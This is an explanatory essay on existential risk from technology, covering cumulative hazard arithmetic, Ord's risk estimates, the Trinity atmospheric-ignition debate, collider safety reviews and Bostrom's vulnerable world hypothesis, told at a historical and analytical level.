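# Does powerful optimisation help or hurt humanity's long-run prospects?

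## The question and the concepts it needs

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An existential catastrophe is the event itself, such as a pandemic that kills everyone or a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Philosophers and economists disagree about how technological progress affects existential risk. Worry about growth goes back at least to the Club of Rome's 1972 report, "Limits to Growth", and returned in 2023 with calls to pause AI development, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) recount in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

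An optimiser is a system that searches many possibilities for those that score best on a stated goal. A route planner that compares thousands of routes to find the fastest is a narrow optimiser, because it handles one problem. A system that could also design drugs and plan a military campaign would be a general one. Random trial would almost never produce a car, a vaccine or a bomb, because each is a very rare arrangement of matter. A powerful optimiser finds such arrangements far more reliably, and it searches in the same way whether the goal is good or bad.

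### The argument and the counterargument

The case for worry runs in four steps.

1. Technology, including powerful optimisers, widens what people can do.
2. Some of the new abilities are destructive on a global scale.
3. Destruction can be permanent, while humanity can usually still have a benefit later if it waits.
4. So faster progress can lower the value of the long-run future, even when its near-term benefits are large.

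Few people dispute that technology widens what people can do. Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, gives a general reason to expect this to include destruction on a global scale. Deep understanding of nature tends to be dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and destructive ends. Relativity and quantum mechanics helped people build the transistor and make many medical advances, but they also helped people build the hydrogen bomb, and Nielsen sees no clear way to get the benefits without the destructive uses. He also asks whether science will some day make catastrophic weapons easy enough for a single person to build, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed as the "vulnerable world hypothesis".

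If a cure arrives ten years late, everyone born afterwards still has it, whereas extinction leaves nobody to benefit from anything. This is why even a small chance of extinction can weigh against very large gains. But the people who die during those ten years never get the cure, and for them the loss is as permanent as any catastrophe. Someone who counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) will therefore take delay much more seriously than someone who also counts people who may come to exist (an impersonal view).

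The conclusion is also only that faster progress *can* lower the value of the future. To conclude that humanity should slow down, one must also show that speed raises the total chance of catastrophe, rather than just making the same catastrophe happen sooner. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is the best-known survey of these dangers, accepts most of the premises without drawing the blanket conclusion. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he agrees with the astronomer Carl Sagan that humanity has grown powerful without growing wise at the same rate, but adds that this is no argument against high technology as such.

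The counterargument is that optimisers solve problems that kill people now, so more people die each year that a solution is delayed. Some of their solutions also reduce catastrophic risk. Vaccines make plagues less dangerous, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that advances in game theory may make nuclear war less likely. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, points out that extra income matters less and less to people as they grow richer, whereas the lives that medicine saves or extends are measured in the same units as the lives that extinction would end.

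Another reply is that people respond to worse threats with stronger governance. Nielsen grew up expecting acid rain, the ozone hole and nuclear war to cause tremendous suffering, but people responded to each. The Vienna and Montreal protocols, for example, helped address the ozone hole. He doubts that this pattern would hold for a sufficiently powerful technology that individuals could easily make. His doubt seems fair, since the Montreal Protocol dealt with governments and a limited number of manufacturers.

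Both sides can be right about their own examples, since vaccines lower one risk and pathogen engineering raises another. They disagree about the total effect on risk of all technologies over all future years, and working that out takes some arithmetic.

### Adding up risk over time

The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per year, given survival so far. A hazard rate of 0.1% means a one in a thousand chance of existential catastrophe this year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use roughly that value for the present day in a simulation, following a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern.

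Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. X can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. For example, a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for a thousand years gives X = 1, and about a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the same rate continued for ever, X would grow without limit and that chance would fall towards zero. If the rate instead halved every hundred years, X would total about 0.14, and the chance would be about 87%.

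So for humanity to have a long future, the hazard rate must not only be low but also fall towards zero, fast enough for its sum over time to stay finite. Anyone who thinks the danger is high today and still hopes for a long future must believe in some version of the "time of perils", Sagan's phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that, at the level of risk he believes in, such a period could last only a few centuries.

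Risks also differ in their source. A state risk lasts as long as a dangerous technology exists, so the total risk grows with time. Keeping nuclear arsenals for twenty years, for example, carries about twice the risk of keeping them for ten. Natural dangers such as asteroids also behave like state risks, although no technology causes them. A transition risk comes from developing or first using a technology, such as switching on a new kind of AI system with unpredictable effects, and does not depend on how much time passes afterwards. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which takes the distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), describes transition risk as a spike and state risk as accumulating steadily.

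EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* ("step" is another word for transition) concludes that a state risk always gives some reason to leave the dangerous state sooner, while a transition risk creates no presumption for or against delay. Many technologies carry both kinds of risk. Nuclear weapons, for example, posed a transition risk when they were first tested, and the stockpiles built since then pose a state risk.

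### Weighing the future against the present

The discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which the weight given to future benefits falls, helps determine how much a lost future counts against a gain today. At 2% a year, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 37% of the same benefit now, one a hundred years away for 14%, and one five hundred years away for less than a hundredth of one per cent. A constant benefit that lasts for ever is worth as much as fifty undiscounted years of it at a rate of 2%, and a thousand at 0.1%. Someone who discounts at 2% can therefore care a good deal about extinction, but mostly because of what it would do to people living in the next century or so.

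The curvature of utility, γ (gamma), measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. For the United States, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If wellbeing today is 6 on this scale and today's consumption counts as 1, his formula for wellbeing is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption at γ = 1, and 7 minus 1 divided by consumption at γ = 2. These formulas give the following values.

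| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Wellbeing if γ = 1 | Wellbeing if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7.39 | 6.75 |
| 8 | 8.08 | 6.88 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 7.00 |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth would add only 1 to the present score of 6, while extinction, which scores 0, would take away all 6. With γ = 1, enough growth could justify any given gamble. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who take γ = 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, argue that when γ is above 1, the consumption benefits of faster progress come mostly in the short run, while the loss from a catastrophe is permanent. The premise that benefits can wait is therefore much stronger for people who think the value of wealth has a ceiling.

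### Natural and human-made risk

Nobody can observe the hazard rate directly, since humanity has never gone extinct. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used how long humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the natural extinction rate. If that rate is μ a year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). A rate of one in 14,000 a year would have given *Homo sapiens* about one chance in a million of lasting its 200,000 years, so they are almost certain that the true rate is lower. They also used the two-million-year record of the whole genus *Homo* with a laxer standard, a one-in-ten chance of lasting that long, and put the natural rate below one in 870,000 a year. People usually quote this second figure, but it is only a "likely" bound, and it assumes that our ancestors' record is a fair guide to our own danger.

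Only survivors can make this estimate, so the rate may have been high and our ancestors lucky. To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled several ways in which a species might become capable of science. If the ability arises through one chance event, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, however rare the event. The reasoning fails only if the ability takes an almost fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible. The bounds also fit the fossil record, in which the typical human-like species lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years.

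We can't use the track record to estimate the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced, so the same paper offers an illustration instead. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times the one-in-14,000 bound and more than 250 times the one-in-870,000 bound. The "one in a thousand" is an assumption, and the three researchers concede that estimates of human-made risk rely "far more on speculation".

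Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* cover the next hundred years. For natural risks, he uses a simpler form of the survival argument. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports it as saying that if the risk of extinction were 1% a century, humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving 2,000 centuries in a row. That chance works out to about two in a billion. He puts the risk from all natural causes together at one in 10,000 a century, close to the one in 8,700 that the bound from the genus *Homo* implies. His full list, as he discussed it with Wiblin and colleagues, follows.

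| Cause | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with humanity's) | 1 in 10 |
| Everything else | between 1 in 30 and 1 in 20 |
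| Total | 1 in 6 |

The total is more than 1,600 times the natural part. Headlines and politicians have repeated it, and *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) mentions a speech by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh. Ord calls these figures his own subjective estimates and warns readers of the book not to take them "to be completely objective", in a passage that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes. His figure for AI, for example, is about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, and neither number comes from data. The total also allows for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. Without them, he would put it at about one in three.

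There are two more reasons to be careful when comparing one in six with one in 870,000. Ord counts every kind of permanent loss, while the natural bound covers only extinction. He also expects much of the danger to come from technologies that will mature later in the century, so dividing his total by a hundred does not give today's annual risk. But even if his total were a hundred times too high, human-made risk would still be more than ten times natural risk.

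### Three claims that need separating

Three claims are distinct, though people who worry about progress often treat them as one: that technology has raised existential risk so far, that more technology will raise it further, and that slowing down would lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also list the first and third as distinct, in slides for a talk on their paper.

The best-supported claim is that technology has raised risk so far. It has also lowered some natural risks. Astronomers have tracked nearly all the large asteroids near Earth, and Ord puts the chance that one of the very largest will hit in the next hundred years at no more than a hundredth of the chance in an average century. But natural risk was tiny to begin with, so even eliminating it would offset very little of the risk that nuclear weapons alone may have added.

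The claim that more technology will raise the risk further is a forecast. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, says new breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the forecast with a hazard rate that either rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles or climbs towards a fixed maximum. The paper uses these curves as cautious assumptions, and a different choice would let the hazard fall again as protective technologies arrive. The optimistic forecast is hardly better supported. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves admit, following the philosopher David Thorstad, that writers have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without a strong defence.

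Even if both of the other claims are true, it does not follow that slowing down would lower the risk. Suppose that existing arsenals carry a small, constant hazard. A world that froze its technology today would keep that hazard for ever, and would sooner or later suffer a catastrophe. In their latest revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high. With a transition risk, a permanent halt would avoid the danger, but postponement alone would not. An experiment that might destroy everything is as dangerous in ten years as it is today, unless somebody uses the time to make it safer or to find out that it was never dangerous.

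## The first atomic bomb test: accepting a small chance of total loss

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Three years later the Manhattan Project, the American programme they belonged to, set off the first one in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity. In between, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the air and kill everyone on Earth. This would have been an almost pure transition risk, since the danger lay in the first use.

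### The question about the air

An atomic bomb works by fission, which splits heavy nuclei such as uranium. Fusion, which joins light nuclei, releases far more energy but needs enormous heat to start. Edward Teller, one of the Berkeley group, hoped to use a fission bomb to ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. He then asked whether the same heat might ignite the nitrogen in the air.

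*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) reprints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe described what followed. Bethe was an authority on fusion who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the laboratory, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He said Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

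Compton was harder to reassure. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) report in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that Compton recalled in his memoir talking with Oppenheimer at his holiday home in Michigan, where they decided that only further experiments could settle the matter. In a Web of Stories recording, Teller said Compton took the danger seriously enough to make it one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory.

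Accounts differ on how settled the question was by the day of the test. Bethe said it was "absolutely clear" beforehand that nothing would happen, and that the physicist Enrico Fermi offered bets on the end of the world only to relieve the tension. In a comment that Horgan prints, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991 and played down the earlier concern. Bethe had sounded more cautious soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time magazine. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

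When Jason Matheny directed CSET, a security and technology centre at Georgetown University, he repeated a more alarming version of the story, in which Fermi put the chance of igniting the atmosphere as high as 10% and nobody did the calculations until after the test. The claim about the calculations conflicts with Bethe's account of his work in 1942. But there is some truth behind it, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse by the time of the test in July 1945, and the report that people now cite dates from August 1946.

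### Why the fire would go out

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote that report. A fire spreads only if each patch of burning material releases energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates for hot air at every temperature.

Wiescher and Langanke explain that the most productive reaction turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so most collisions at ordinary bomb temperatures don't lead to fusion. The three physicists had no measurements, so in their most pessimistic calculation they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse.

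The hot nuclei lose some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes. The inside of a star is opaque to them, which is one reason a star can keep burning and the atmosphere cannot.

The report's "safety factor" was the ratio of the energy the air would lose to the energy fusion would release. The fire dies out when this ratio is above 1. It stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air grew hotter. Wellerstein puts its lowest value, under the most pessimistic assumption, at about 1.6. He says this low point lies at tens of billions of degrees, whereas Wiescher and Langanke say that bombs heat the air to only a few million. The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, says that only bombs far larger than any then planned could reach the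 dangerous temperatures. Even then, light passing through such a large volume of hot air would carry off still more of the electrons' energy.

The three physicists ended by admitting that their argument was complex and lacked a proper experimental basis, and they called for more work.

That work came over the next thirty years, and all of it supported the same conclusion. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis from first principles, and Breit's group reached essentially the same result. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, without telling the young experimenters what the measurements were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

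In 1975 the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a bomb of 375 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), more than seven times the largest ever exploded. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reports that the simulation set nitrogen's reactivity at five times the pessimistic value assumed in 1946. That increase exceeds the margin of 1.6 at the worst temperature, but the simulated air cooled too quickly for the burning to spread. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy, and Batzel, the laboratory's director, called ignition "completely impossible".

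So the danger was never real. The measurements are better evidence for this than the world's survival after Trinity, since nobody would have been left to record a catastrophe. But the people who approved the test did not have those measurements, and the quality of their decision depends on what they knew in July 1945.

### Three in a million

The best-known estimate of the risk, and the least reliable, comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller. Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was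 "no chance whatever" of ignition. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

Another reason for doubt is that the 1946 report contains a ratio of energies but no probability, and the physics gives no way to convert a safety factor of 1.6 into three chances in a million. Any such number would have to be somebody's judgement of how likely the physicists were to be wrong. Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which seems inconsistent with accepting any risk. In any case, Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

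The figure still shows what such a limit would imply. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so in expected deaths (the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number it would kill), a test at Compton's supposed limit of three in a million was as bad as one certain to kill about 7,000 people. At one in three million, expected deaths would be under 800. The Second World War killed more than 7,000 people on an average day, so a planner who believed that the bomb would shorten the war could have accepted either number.

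That calculation counts only people alive at the time. Including future generations makes the expected loss far larger. The risk also fell on billions of people, most of them in countries that had no say in the test.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, report that the designers expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen. Fallout reached inhabited islands and irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of them.

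The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, forms of the element with different numbers of neutrons. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, which made more tritium and so more fusion. According to Ord and colleagues, the neglected isotope contributed most of the energy. The designers understood the general theory well enough but had left this reaction out of their model.

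These were some of the best nuclear physicists in the world, working at the laboratory that had produced the ignition report, and their prediction was wrong by a factor of two to four. An error that large in the wrong direction would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the Bravo prediction was a best guess, while the ignition report deliberately overstated the danger and had a second margin in the temperatures that bombs could reach.

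Wiescher and Langanke point out that the ignition report also left out a reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb strike nitrogen and turn it into radioactive carbon. This reaction happened to be one that could not set the air alight, but it did affect the whole planet. By the 1960s, bomb tests had doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

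Ord and colleagues use cases like Bravo to make a general point. A safety report gives the chance of disaster *if its argument is sound*. What people need to know is the chance of disaster overall, and this includes the possibility that the argument has a flaw. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The first half of the formula is then just under one in a billion. The second half is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

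The same calculation works for a report that declares a disaster impossible. If Bethe's argument was right, the chance of igniting the air was zero. But someone in 1945 who saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious mistake in the argument, and a three-in-a-thousand chance of ignition if there was one, would have put the overall chance of ignition at exactly three in a million.

Ord and colleagues give an example of each of the three places an argument can fail. Bravo was a failure of the *model*, the simplified description of the case at hand. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of *theory*, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a failure of *calculation*, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

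Retractions of scientific papers offer one way to estimate how often arguments fail. One statistical study of biomedical journals suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. This range is only a rough guide to physics. It may be too low, because many flawed papers are never caught, or too high, because a flawed paper can still reach the right conclusion.

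The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were one in a million in the example above, the correction would hardly matter, because the total would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows what value to use. To the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it, they reply that an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if their argument is 90% likely to be wrong, the 10% chance that it is right raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

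### What the collider reviews did

Particle colliders raised the same problem in peacetime. They smash particles together at close to the speed of light, and before two of them started running, people asked whether the collisions could destroy the Earth. They feared the collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself, or a small black hole that might swallow the planet.

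Physicists argued that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, was safe because cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them. A 1999 analysis used this reasoning to put the strangelet risk below two in a billion per year of operation. However, the argument had about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

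In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of how often planets are destroyed. They corrected for this with models of when planets form, and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. The repaired bound was lower than the original, which shows why a flaw in a safety argument should not be treated as evidence of danger.

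Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, took a different approach to black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Their 2008 review offered three lines of defence:

1. Several different physical theories predict that such black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they did not evaporate, those made by cosmic rays would carry electric charge, which would make them likely to get stuck in the Earth. For the Earth's survival to be no comfort, they would have to shed that charge quickly, and known physics suggests that stable black holes could not.
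3. If they could, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail, so a single mistake would not overturn the conclusion. If the three were independent and each had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They are not fully independent, since the same people made all three and relied on much of the same physics, but they are still far more reliable than one long chain of reasoning.

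Ord and colleagues praised the review but thought it insufficient on its own. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, with 6.5 billion people alive, and the review had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. Nobody had offered a reason to think it was that low, and CERN went ahead with the collider.

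The review gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that one of the review's authors, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. It objects that a number like this is far smaller than the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. That seems right, because the figure holds only if the argument has no flaws, and no human argument deserves that much trust.

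### Should a tiny probability decide?

If a risk can't be reduced to zero and the stakes are large enough, weighing expected losses can lead to strange conclusions. Suppose the chance of igniting the air had been one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), and that 10²⁰ people might live in the future if humanity survived. The expected loss would be 100,000 lives, so by that measure the physicists should have cancelled the test unless it promised to save more. Philosophers call a decision rule "fanatical" if it lets any probability, however small, outweigh every ordinary concern once the stakes are high enough. The usual example is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that, under such a rule, even a minute chance he is telling the truth makes it rational to hand it over.

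Some people thought the slightest risk should have been enough to stop the test. In March 1946, before a planned underwater bomb test, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that any argument for running even the smallest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. But almost no action would meet that standard. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their own reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it is safe. They reply that there is no known way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

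This argument works for pencils but not for the Trinity test. Teller had named a mechanism by which the test could set the air on fire, and there was no matching reason to think that calling off the test would do so. Where such a mechanism exists, however unlikely, the risks do not cancel out and the problem of fanaticism remains.

One response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. Ord and colleagues say that a risk is always at least as bad as its expected loss, whether one simply multiplies probability by loss or is also averse to risk. Anyone who uses a cutoff must reject this claim. Cutoffs also allow a large risk to be divided into small ones that are each ignored. If everyone ignores risks below one in a million, a thousand laboratories can each run an experiment with a risk of one in two million, and together they create a risk of about one in two thousand. To prevent this,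 the cutoff would have to apply to the whole series of experiments, and it is not obvious where a series begins and ends.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging is beside the point for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny", and compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Ord's figure of one in thirty for engineered pandemics is about 11,000 times Compton's supposed limit. People insure their houses against much less likely losses, so taking a one in thirty chance of catastrophe seriously doesn't require an unusual theory of decision.

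The reply depends on those figures, which rest on judgement. The EA Forum user bgarfinkel suggests that people worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse, because closer study makes most alarming dangers look smaller. Atmospheric ignition fits this pattern well, as the fear faded because physicists could measure how nitrogen behaves. Accelerator measurements can't settle fears about AI or engineered pandemics in the same way. bgarfinkel does not conclude that people should relax, since a risk that nobody can analyse might also be worse than it looks.

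In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that competition with China could push AI developers into excessive risks, much as the Manhattan Project had tested its bomb while thinking that it might ignite the oxygen in the air. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* disputes the comparison. The concern was about nitrogen, not oxygen, and the physicists who had done the calculations did not expect it to ignite. Their argument gave a mechanism that others could check, and nobody has yet produced an argument of that quality for either a high or a low estimate of the risk from AI.

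## Engineered pathogens: whether progress puts mass destruction within reach of small groups

One government could have called off the Trinity test, but a weapon that thousands of people could make would be much harder to stop, because every one of them would have to hold back. Engineered pathogens are the main example, since a germ that spreads from person to person can travel around the world without a missile. On Ord's list, AI is the only single cause ranked as more dangerous.

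### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because people cannot un-invent things. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

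Bostrom's main illustration begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough.

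Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists it dismissed would have wondered what it was hiding, and some would have worked it out. Once a few cities had burned, governments might have confiscated batteries and banned glass, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and live under constant surveillance. In his pessimistic version, societies fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

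The hypothesis itself is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal.
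- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true without an existential catastrophe. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but mostly discusses the weaker one. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

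Critics object that the urn makes progress look like a lottery. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković points out that engineers develop every technology through a long series of steps, most of which build on existing technologies. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and the links between them, so that they can identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. Bostrom partly anticipates the objection by suggesting that we imagine balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, strings that tie some balls to others, and many people reaching into the urn at once.

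The events of 1933 give some support to each view. Szilard saw the possibility of a bomb more than five years before anyone discovered that uranium could split, so at least one person could predict where the research might lead. But Rutherford, who knew far more nuclear physics than Szilard, predicted wrongly.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts black balls by what would go wrong.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
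|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and people who expect it to do good cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain both the ability to devastate civilisation and a strong incentive to do so | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape almost unharmed |
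| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage, and the damage adds up to devastation | A climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one |

One disaster can fit more than one type. Suppose careful calculation had given a 1% chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the air, and ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Nobody would have wanted the resulting disaster, but Bostrom would count it as Type 2a because competition between the two countries would have caused it.

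The argument about small groups concerns Type 1 problems. Governments could also race one another to develop biological weapons, which would be a Type 2a problem.

### Why biology is the test case

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how much damage it does. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, and thinks most cities might well survive. If those five people could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

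The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people have the necessary skill. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, but nearly all of them lack the ability. Suppose 30,000 people could make such a germ and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wanted to would be about 3%. With a million capable people it would be 63%, and with ten million it would be over 99.9%.

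This calculation assumes that skill and motive are unrelated, but years of study might put off people who mainly want to kill, or a determined killer might study biology for that purpose. Even skilled people who want to cause a catastrophe often fail.

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Even so, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people. Terrorist groups have had far fewer resources, but Bostrom notes that both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

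Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reports that Aum had recruited more than 10,000 people by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders, who had been predicting the apocalypse, began trying to start it. They set up chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people.

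Aum's attacks killed dozens. Its biological attacks were even less effective than its chemical ones. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, but they had grown a harmless strain and nobody fell ill.

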